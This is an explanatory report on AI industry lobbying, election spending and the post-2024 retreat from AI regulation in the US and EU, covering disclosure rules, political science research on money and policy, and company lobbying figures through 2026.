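# AI industry lobbying and political spending, and the retreat from AI regulation after 2024

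## What was rolled back, and how companies can spend money on politics

AI industry lobbying is the attempt by companies that build, supply or finance artificial intelligence to influence the laws that govern it. In the United States it grew quickly after 2024, through paid lobbyists, advocacy groups and election committees. Over the same period, the federal government dropped its main safety rules for advanced AI and tried to stop the states from writing their own. The European Union postponed part of its AI Act, a broad law passed in 2024. Some people connect the money with the policy. State lawmakers and safety advocates called one of the federal proposals a gift to an industry that wants to avoid accountability, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The officials who carried out the policy give other reasons, mainly the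 race with China and the burden of their predecessors' rules.

"Regulatory retreat" here means the withdrawal, delay or weakening, after 2024, of binding AI rules that governments had adopted or were preparing. By early December 2026, part of the retreat had begun to reverse, while the AI industry's spending on lobbying and politics remained high.

### The retreat and the resistance to it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a quantity that only the largest training runs reach. The reports had to cover the training, the protection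 of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Donald Trump revoked the order, along with others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

The debate then moved to the states. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas suggested one form of it, a ten-year moratorium on states making or enforcing AI laws. Supporters had cut it to five years by the time senators removed it from the budget bill, The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Democrats celebrated the vote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1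 Vote*. Three weeks later, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of policy goals. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the plan as nonbinding.

In December Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of the later American dates in the table come from two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best guide to the June 2026 order. The last entry in the table concerns floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states keep stricter laws.

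| Date | Act | Direction and legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Retreat; ends a federal reporting duty | White House |
| May–June 2025 | Republicans in Congress propose a moratorium on state AI laws | Retreat; never became law | WCCB Charlotte |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate strips out the moratorium, 99 to 1 | Against the retreat | Broadband Breakfast |
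| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Retreat; goals only | McDermott Will & Emery |
| During 2025 | States enact 131 AI laws, on a trade association's count | Against the retreat; binding | Broadband Breakfast |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Retreat; lawsuits and conditions on funding | Federal Register |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a light national standard | Retreat; a request | Broadband Breakfast |
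| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act of 2024 with a weaker law | Retreat; binding | Broadband Breakfast |
| After 7 May 2026 | Connecticut's governor signs a broad AI law, SB 5 | Against the retreat; binding | Broadband Breakfast |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on government review of new models | Partly against the retreat; voluntary for companies | Congressional Research Service |
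| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a claim that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's | Retreat; a draft | Broadband Breakfast |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 | Retreat; delays binding duties | EU Digital Omnibus |
| 23 July 2026 | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states adding certain duties for developers | Mixed; a bill | Broadband Breakfast |
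| 19 November 2026 | One of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlines a rewrite with floor preemption | Against the retreat; full text still unpublished | Broadband Breakfast |

Only three entries removed or delayed a binding duty: the January 2025 revocation, Colorado's new law and the European delay. The others are a defeated proposal, a list of goals, a request to Congress, a draft statement and an order under which the Justice Department can sue states and the Commerce Department can withhold some broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws this way. He may be right about the law, but the order may still influence what states do. Colorado rewrote its act while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were suing over it, before any court had ruled.

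### Four industries under one name

"The AI industry" covers at least four kinds of business. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. Large platforms, such as Meta, Amazon and also Google, put AI into services they already sell to enormous numbers of people. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, supply the processors. Venture investors own stakes in young AI companies, and Andreessen Horowitz is the most active of these investors in politics.

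These businesses want different rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying for permission to sell advanced chips in China. The big platforms' trade association wants a single national rulebook for AI. The developers are split. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz are main funders of Leading the Future, a campaign network that opposes state AI rules, while Anthropic is a large funder of the rival group Public First, which backs candidates who favour stricter rules.

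### Where the money can go, and what the public sees

A company can lobby federal officials through its own employees or through a lobbying firm, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers both. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts covered officials more than once for a paying client and who, over any three-month period, spends at least 20 per cent of the time worked for that client on lobbying. An organisation that employs lobbyists must register if its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter. A firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Both file a quarterly report, called the lobbying disclosure, that lists the subjects they lobbied on and the amount they spent or earned. Twice a year they also report political contributions, including gifts to presidential libraries. Federal auditors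 check the reported amounts against lobbyists' own documents for reviews such as the GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*.

A company's reported lobbying expenses include what it pays to outside firms, so adding its filings to theirs counts that money twice. If a company spends $400,000 on its staff and $100,000 on a firm, it reports $500,000, and the firm reports the same $100,000 as income. Adding the two filings gives $600,000, which is $100,000 too much.

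The filings also leave out a lot. They give one total for the quarter without dividing it by subject, so they don't show how much a company with dozens of interests spent on AI. Most career civil servants are not covered officials, so a company can argue its case to the career staff who draft technical standards without making a "lobbying contact". Testimony to a committee doesn't count as a contact either, and lobbying of state and local governments falls outside the federal definition, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2018) explains. Excluding state lobbying leaves a large gap for AI because so many of the disputed rules are state rules, though states may have their own disclosure laws.

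A chief executive who courts the president personally, as Huang did, can easily stay under the 20 per cent threshold. That threshold governs who must register, so a registered company need not list him as a lobbyist but should still count the cost of his time.

Trade associations lobby on behalf of many companies at once and file in their own names. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which wants the single rulebook, opposed Connecticut's bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor for a veto, which he refused. Its chief economist had earlier estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Under the House guidance, an association must name an organisation that contributes more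 than $5,000 in a quarter and also helps to plan or supervise the lobbying. A member that only pays dues counts as passive, and the association need not name it. The public therefore cannot see which CCIA members wanted to fight the Connecticut bill or what each of them paid towards doing so.

Separate law governs election spending. The Code of Federal Regulations bars corporations from giving money to federal candidates or coordinating spending with them, but lets them fund committees that spend independently, known as super PACs (political action committees). Super PACs date from 2010, when an appeals court struck down the limits on contributions to such committees. Before the ruling, an individual could give one of them at most $5,000 a year, according to PBS's *New political groups face zero spending and donation limits*. They may now accept unlimited sums from people, companies and unions,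 according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. A super PAC may pay for an advertisement that urges voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, but not in cooperation with the candidate or party, or at their suggestion.

Super PACs must report their receipts and spending, which makes them the most open of these channels. But when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit and may not reveal who funded it. Spending can also be hard to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that committees in the Leading the Future network had hidden payments by passing them through shell companies.

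That nonprofit is often a 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code. It can campaign on issues without limit and do some electoral work, as long as elections are not its main purpose, and it generally does not have to name its donors. Both AI networks have one. Leading the Future has Build American AI, and Public First has Public First Action. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026 because Anthropic announced it. The company later said that the money could not pay for election advertising, which outsiders could not have learned from a federal filing.

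Think tanks are the least visible channel. Most are charities, which may keep their donors' names from the public. A company's research for its own meetings with officials counts as a lobbying expense, but if it gives the same sum to an institute whose scholars then publish a paper on the same bill, the gift usually appears in no lobbying report. Outsiders can't tell from the gift whether it changed what the scholars wrote, and many would have written the same thing without it. Any total based on federal filings is a lower bound on what the industry spent, and the missing part is probably largest for spending in the states and on policy research.

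### The question and the rival explanations

Would the retreat have happened, and gone as far and as fast, if AI companies and their investors had spent little on politics, but the 2024 election, the technology and the competition from China had been the same? The answer may differ for the retreat's direction, extent and speed. For example, the spending might have done nothing to start the retreat but still have taken it much further.

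The draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government 90 days to examine a new model before release, and the final version gave it 30, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. A change of president can explain why the scheme is voluntary, but it explains the shorter review period much less well. To explain that, we would need to know who asked for the change.

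If a company asked for a policy and got it, that doesn't show that the company's influence caused the decision. A company may ask for what it already expects to receive, and firms tend to spend most when a decision is near, so spending can be a response to policy as well as a cause of it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A government that deregulates out of conviction may enrich the same companies without having been captured.

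As the table shows, Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after the revocation of Biden's order, the moratorium vote and the Action Plan, so its advertisements can't have caused any of them. Lobbying, personal donations to politicians and the expectation of future campaign money remain possible causes.

Besides money, four things could explain the rollback. The most obvious is the change of government. Biden's AI order was the 59th of 78 actions that Trump cancelled in a single document on 20 January 2025. The document's opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but does not mention AI. A lobbyist could have asked for the AI order to be included, but a new president who was already cancelling his predecessor's orders had little need of prompting.

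Ideology, as distinct from party, may explain the hostility to Colorado's AI law better than it explains the wish to preempt AI laws in all fifty states. In his December 2025 order, Trump complained that state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to him, likewise wants federal law to separate child safety and transparency from what it calls Colorado-style mandates. But conservative conviction also worked against preemption. Seventeen Republican governors and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium.

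Competition with China appears in nearly every official justification. The Action Plan opens by describing a race for global dominance, and Trump said in May 2026 that he had held back the order on model review because he didn't want to endanger the American lead. In December 2025, he cited a race with adversaries as a reason to oppose state AI laws, but that same month his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The decision suggests that staying ahead of China wasn't the administration's only concern, though some defenders of chip sales argue that they keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. It is also hard to separate the influence of the China argument from the influence of company money, since companies can pay to spread the argument.

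Official concern about the most capable AI models does not appear to have fallen as the retreat from regulation went on. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that his administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This counts against the last rival explanation for the retreat, that governments relaxed because they learned advanced AI was less dangerous than it had seemed in 2023.

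## What studies of other industries show about money and policy

Researchers have studied political spending by farmers, energy companies, telephone firms and many other interests for decades. They describe four ways in which money could change a policy. A donor may trade campaign money for legislators' votes, or pay for meetings with officials. A lobby may do part of the work of legislators who already agree with it. A group with a large account may frighten legislators without spending any of the money on them. Much of the research that found no influence looked only for the trade in votes, so it is weak evidence against the other three.

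### Votes and meetings

Political donations are hard to explain as a trade of money for votes. Neither side can enforce the bargain, since a legislator can take the money and vote the other way, and a donor who got the vote can decline to give again. Repeated dealing may solve this, because both have reputations to protect, but the sums also seem too small. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite Thomas Stratmann's work on the timing of farm groups' donations. The groups gave more around votes on the farm bills of 1985 and 1990, but only $180 more for the first and $130 more for the second. Donors also gave most to legislators who already agreed with them, whose votes they had the least need to buy.

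*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, argues that campaign giving is mostly a way of taking part in politics, because most of the money came from individuals in modest amounts. If donations bought policy, companies should have given far more, considering what a favourable law can be worth. The paper predates super PACs, to which a single donor can give tens of millions of dollars, so the small sums of earlier decades are weak evidence about AI money.

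The method used in the older studies can also mislead in either direction, as Kalla and Broockman explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. They report that more than three-quarters of the research in the 2003 survey was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions. If donors give to legislators who already agree with them, donations and friendly votes will go together even when the money does nothing. Researchers can also miss a real effect when donors give to waverers and win some of them over, because the recipients may look no friendlier than other legislators.

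Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet its local members who wanted a bill to ban a chemical. All the members who had agreed to attend were campaign donors. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar records and picked one office at random from each group. The email to that office called the visitors "local campaign donors", without saying who they had donated to, while the emails to the other two called them "local constituents".

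| Most senior person the visitors met | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

The word "donors" hardly affected whether an office agreed to a meeting, but it did affect who attended. Eight of the 64 "donor" offices sent a member of Congress or a chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 others. Because these counts are small, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The experiment also doesn't show whether the meetings changed anything. Nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the bill never came to a vote. Nor does the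 experiment show why staff cared about donors. They may have hoped for money or assumed that donors knew more about the subject.

Lobbyists' revenue gives a second measure of what access is worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, followed lobbyists who had worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue those lobbyists generated fell by 24 per cent and stayed down. The fall was larger if the senator had held a powerful committee post. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about tax or energy, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Lobbyists' revenue doesn't show whether the clients' spending changed policy.

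### Helping people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who are already their allies, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff argue that these allies lack time rather than conviction. A legislator who wants much influence on a law needs someone to draft amendments, count votes and answer objections. Legislative offices have few staff and many issues, while a lobbyist can work on one issue full time.

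Their model borrows from the economics of household budgets. A legislator's office divides its effort between issue A and everything else. A budget line marks the combinations of progress the office can achieve, and a set of curves describes how the legislator values progress on A against progress elsewhere. The office chooses the point where the line touches the highest curve it can reach. A lobbyist's help moves the budget line, whereas bribery or persuasion would change the curves.

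The form of a lobbyist's help affects how much work an office does on a bill. Suppose an office has 40 hours of staff time a week and gives four of them to an AI bill. A lobbyist who hands over a finished speech might save it two hours. If the legislator's priorities haven't changed, the office will put only a tenth of the saved time, 12 minutes, back into the AI bill and use the rest for other things. If the lobbyist instead offers an hour of work for every hour the office puts in, the same four hours produce eight hours' worth of work on the bill, and the legislator may decide that such a productive issue deserves more staff time. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying mostly resembles this second arrangement, a matching grant, because a lobbyist can't introduce an amendment and needs the legislator's effort.

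The theory explains why legislators welcome friendly campaigners who have no money to donate, and why they sometimes call lobbyists for help. It also implies that voting records can miss lobbying's influence. A senator who has always disliked state AI laws might use an industry's draft text and vote count to turn that opinion into an amendment, but would have voted the same way without the help. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying can distort representation without corrupting any representative, because interest groups that can afford to provide this help get more of their allies' time.

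Their article presents a theory and tests it against patterns that other researchers had already found. It allows for an exception: lobbyists should try to change minds when a legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is approaching, and nobody knows which side will win. In their view, these conditions seldom occur together. Hall and Miler (2008) apply the idea to government agencies, where lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge officials' decisions. Their work is useful for studying AI policy because so much of the American retreat from regulation went through the executive branch.

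### Money in reserve

Political spending can also work as a threat. When a group spends heavily against one politician, as the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC did in 2024, other politicians notice. Some of them drop or soften a bill, so the group has no reason to spend money against them. The public record shows the campaign against the first politician, but the others appear to have changed their views for their own reasons.

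Comparing legislators who received money with those who didn't would miss the effect of the threat, because both groups might have reacted to it. Kalla and Broockman liken such research to police deciding that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. Their own experiment could reflect the same mechanism, since the emails never claimed that the visitors had given to the legislator they wanted to meet. An office might have wanted to attract the next donation or keep it from an opponent, but the experiment can't separate these motives from others.

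Deterrence is therefore hard to disprove. An industry that spends little against legislators may have frightened them already, or it may not matter to them. One test would be to compare legislators facing close elections or well-funded primary challengers with retiring colleagues who were equally sympathetic to a bill. If the threat of spending deters legislators, the first group should back away from the bill more often. Similar rates in both groups would suggest another cause.

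### How often the richer side wins

Famous lobbying scandals are a poor guide to ordinary politics, because few people write about the campaigns that failed. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech tried to avoid this bias in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist for each one to name the latest federal issue they had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments to clinical social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

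Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The side with more lobbyists, more donations and bigger budgets won only half the time, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. This is partly because each side of an issue usually included both rich and poor organisations, as Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues recall in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, so companies were often spending against each other. About 40 per cent of the most important advocates were government officials pushing for an outcome themselves.

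Defending existing policy did predict success. A proposal in Congress has to get through committees, two chambers and often a filibuster, and opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of existing policy also engaged in far fewer lobbying activities than those who wanted change.

A lobbying campaign can fail even when it has money and no organised opposition. *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007) opens its analysis of resources with a campaign that telephone companies and nearly 100 other groups began in 1999 to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on telephone service. Consumer groups supported them, and there was a budget surplus to pay for the cut. Then the economy weakened, Congress lost interest in tax cuts outside the president's plan, and the tax stayed in place.

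Despite these results, business often succeeded. Business and citizen groups did equally well when they faced opposition, the researchers wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015), which analysed the same issues, found that when business faced no opposition, it got what it wanted 89 per cent of the time after four years. Unopposed requests tended to be narrow and technical, and few outsiders noticed them.

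The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, also disputes the gloomy reading of the 60 per cent failure rate. It argues that getting anything through Washington is so hard that a 40 per cent success rate is impressive, and that lobbies with the patience and money to keep an idea alive are ready when an opening comes. That is a fair objection to a study limited to four years. Another is that existing law reflects earlier lobbying victories, which a study of current disputes can't count. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner says of the wealthy in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*.

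*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 that pollsters had asked the public about. For each, they recorded the views of middle-income and affluent Americans, the positions of major interest groups, and whether the government made the change within four years. The views of the affluent and the positions of organised groups, especially business groups, helped predict what the government did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for these, the views of middle-income people added almost nothing to the prediction.

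Omar Bashir re-examined the same data in 2015 and argued that the statistical test was prone to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, also used the data and reported that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine-tenths of the proposals, and that the affluent won 53 per cent of the time when the two groups disagreed. These criticisms weaken the claim about ordinary citizens much more than the one about interest groups. But Gilens and Page counted which groups took which side, not what they spent, so even an undisputed result would not show what effect money has. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles the two studies by arguing that a small, entrenched set of groups tends to get its way, while the total spent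 by each side largely cancels out.

Agencies may be easier for business to influence than Congress, though researchers also disagree about this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on public comments, the written submissions that agencies must consider before they issue a rule. Early studies found little sign of business dominance. Susan Yackee and her co-authors later found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study by Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no matching change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a company's argument so that their rejection of it will hold up in court.

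### Why a small effect can justify a large budget

If a proposed rule would cost a firm $500 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is $200 million. If lobbying cuts the chance to 39 per cent, the expected cost falls to $195 million. A $5 million lobbying budget therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance by one percentage point, and saves the firm money if it lowers it by more. In general, lobbying pays when the reduction in probability is greater than the budget divided by the cost of the rule, here 5/500.

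A study of 98 issues could not detect an effect of that size. A researcher would need roughly 37,500 lobbied bills, and as many comparable bills without lobbying, to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 39 per cent passage rate from a 40 per cent one at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Heavy spending on lobbying can therefore be sensible even when studies find weak results. A large budget is mainly evidence that the company thinks a lot is at stake.

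Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examined the energy industry's lobbying on the federal energy bills of 2007 and 2008. Kang found that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law, yet she estimated the average return on lobbying spending at more than 130 per cent. A small effect can produce a high return when a policy is worth far more to companies than they spend lobbying on it. Like any such estimate, the figure depends on a model, in this case of how companies choose their lobbying budgets.

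Delay can also be worth paying for. If the firm discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, putting off a single $500 million cost by one year is worth about $45 million. The same $5 million then breaks even if it raises the chance of a year's delay by 11 percentage points. That is harder to achieve than a one-point increase, but a postponement usually meets less resistance than a repeal. Where a rule imposes costs every year, a one-year delay also means the firm never pays that year's costs.

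The arithmetic doesn't show that lobbying has any effect. The firm has to guess the effect in advance and may be wrong. If opponents match its $5 million, the two efforts may cancel out, with each side still afraid to stop. When a rule hurts ten firms, each has a reason to let the other nine pay for lobbying, which is one reason trade associations exist.

### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could disprove. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

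Agreement between a policy and an industry's wishes establishes at most part of the second point, as Carpenter argues and Tran and colleagues note. For example, developers would presumably prefer the cut from 90 days to 30 in the government's review period for new AI models. To call the change capture, a critic would need to explain why the longer period served the public better, perhaps because testers can't find dangerous cyber capabilities in a month. The critic would also need evidence that a company pressed for the cut and that its pressure influenced the decision, such as dated drafts, correspondence, or an account from someone who was present. Officials might have shortened the period because they thought a 90-day review would make the country lose its lead over China, in which case the companies got what they wanted without capture.

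The standard is harder to apply when lobbying works as a subsidy, because the company is helping an official who already agreed with it. A critic could still prove capture by showing that the official did more than they would have done without the company's drafting, research and vote counts. But almost none of that help leaves a public record, so a failure to meet the standard may mean only that the evidence isn't available.

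Carpenter also distinguishes two kinds of regulatory capture. In the older economic theory, an established industry wants regulation because rules keep competitors out. In what he calls corrosive capture, the industry wants rules removed or left unenforced. Most accusations about AI after 2024 are of corrosive capture. A large developer that supported a licensing scheme too expensive for its smaller rivals would raise suspicion of the older kind.

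### What this predicts for AI

AI companies should find it easier to stop a law than to pass one. When the retreat began, Congress had passed no general statute on advanced AI, so a company that opposed one only had to prevent change. Preemption reverses this, because a company that wants to override state laws needs a majority in both chambers, while the states need only enough allies to stall the bill. The 99–1 vote against the moratorium fits this pattern. However, four years is a reasonable time to wait before calling such a campaign a failure, and by December 2025 its supporters were already trying another route.

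Status quo bias barely protects an executive order. The study of 98 issues linked large reforms to a change of president far more often than to donations or the hiring of lobbyists, Pacific Standard reports. A change of president may therefore explain an order's revocation better than money does. On that evidence, Biden's AI order was likely to be revoked after the 2024 election regardless of what the companies spent.

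The AI industry's lobbying should also work better on issues that get little public attention. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, cite research that found a direct link between lobbying and what happened to bills, and a weaker link when the public was paying attention. For AI, the less visible issues probably include definitions, computing thresholds, reporting deadlines and the length of review periods, where a company's engineers know more than officials do and opponents may not turn up. A ban on state AI laws is much harder to pass without attracting attention.

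The power to block legislation should matter less in Europe, because most proposals from the European Commission eventually become law. According to *When and why does business lose*, business in the EU loses more often than not, and at best limits its losses. A company facing the AI Act would do better to seek a later deadline or narrower obligations than to hope for repeal.

Colorado fits these predictions badly. Its AI Act was already law and well known, which should have protected it, but the legislature replaced it with a weaker law. The federal lawsuit may explain why. The scale of AI election spending could also make the predictions wrong, since nearly all the evidence on resources predates super PACs. If Congress overrode state AI laws in a prominent, contested vote, despite organised opposition, the older studies would be a poor guide to this industry.

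## Lobbying disclosures: who spent how much, and on what

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each reported record federal lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2026. Together they spent slightly less than Meta, whose own spending was lower than at the start of 2025. Most of the growth since 2024 came from companies that had barely lobbied before. The companies with the biggest budgets had many interests in Washington besides AI.

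### The filings since 2023

The 2023 figures in the table come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and most 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The main sources for 2026 are Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta's latest figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Several of the upper and lower limits are based on UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

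| Millions of dollars | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | under 0.3 | under 1 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | – | under 2 | under 2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.69 | 2 or more |

Anthropic hired an outside lobbying firm in March 2023 and registered its own lobbyists a year later. Its quarterly reports, collected by the website Legilist, add up to $720,000 for 2024. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios (2025), then $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia reported spending $640,000 in all of 2024, about half of what it spent in the second quarter of 2026.

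Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Its reported spending fell slightly, from about $19.6 million in the first nine months of 2025 to $19.0 million in the same months of 2026.

### Why the published totals disagree

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, reported that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reported a figure of $41.8 million for the first half of 2026. The figures measure different things, and neither is the amount AI companies spent on AI policy.

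*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, by Bloomberg Government, added up the income on every lobbying firm's report that contained a word connected with AI, including "big data", "autonomous vehicles" and "smart glasses". If a client paid a firm to work on AI, tax and trade, the whole fee counted. The total left out lobbying by companies' own employees, which can be most of what a company spends. Bloomberg Government found that Andreessen Horowitz's payments to outside lobbyists rose by more than 220 per cent, to $1 million in 2025, which implies about $300,000 in 2024. Axios put Andreessen Horowitz's total lobbying spending for 2024 at $1.7 million, so Bloomberg Government's method would have picked up less than a fifth of it.

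The same method is still useful for showing growth. Lobbying firms earned almost $420 million from AI-related work between 2019 and 2025, including nearly $300 million from 2023 onward. They earned about as much in 2025 alone as in 2019 through 2022 combined.

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers 11 technology companies and their main trade associations, and counts all the lobbying spending they reported, on any subject. On that basis, spending rose by 10 per cent from the first half of 2025. Comparing Issue One's reports from different years could give a different growth rate, because the list of companies changed. Minkin (2025), in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, gave $36 million for eight companies in the first half of 2025. Comparing that with the later figure of $41.8 million would suggest growth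 of 16 per cent.

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a third figure, $109 million for lobbying by the big technology companies in 2025. This overlaps with the $130 million, so adding the two would count some payments twice.

Spending totals differ even for a single company. Google reported $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026, but Issue One gives $5.3 million for Google's parent, Alphabet. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) explains that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries. Many news reports use only the Google filing.

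Other differences are mistakes. The website Legis1 puts Anthropic's lobbying spending from 2023 to September 2025 at $4.94 million, but it seems to have counted one quarter's spending and most of the fees for outside lobbyists twice. Anthropic's own quarterly reports, which start in 2024 and should already include such fees, add up to $3.01 million. Adding the $1.02 million that Legis1 lists for three outside firms and a $910,000 report that Anthropic later corrected to $920,000 gives Legis1's total. The true total was probably about $3.3 million, including what Anthropic paid outside lobbyists in 2023, before it filed its own reports.

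The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the latest quarter, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have made the same error of adding the income of outside firms. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' different accounting methods, but the filed amounts already reflect those methods, so they can't explain why POGO's total is higher.

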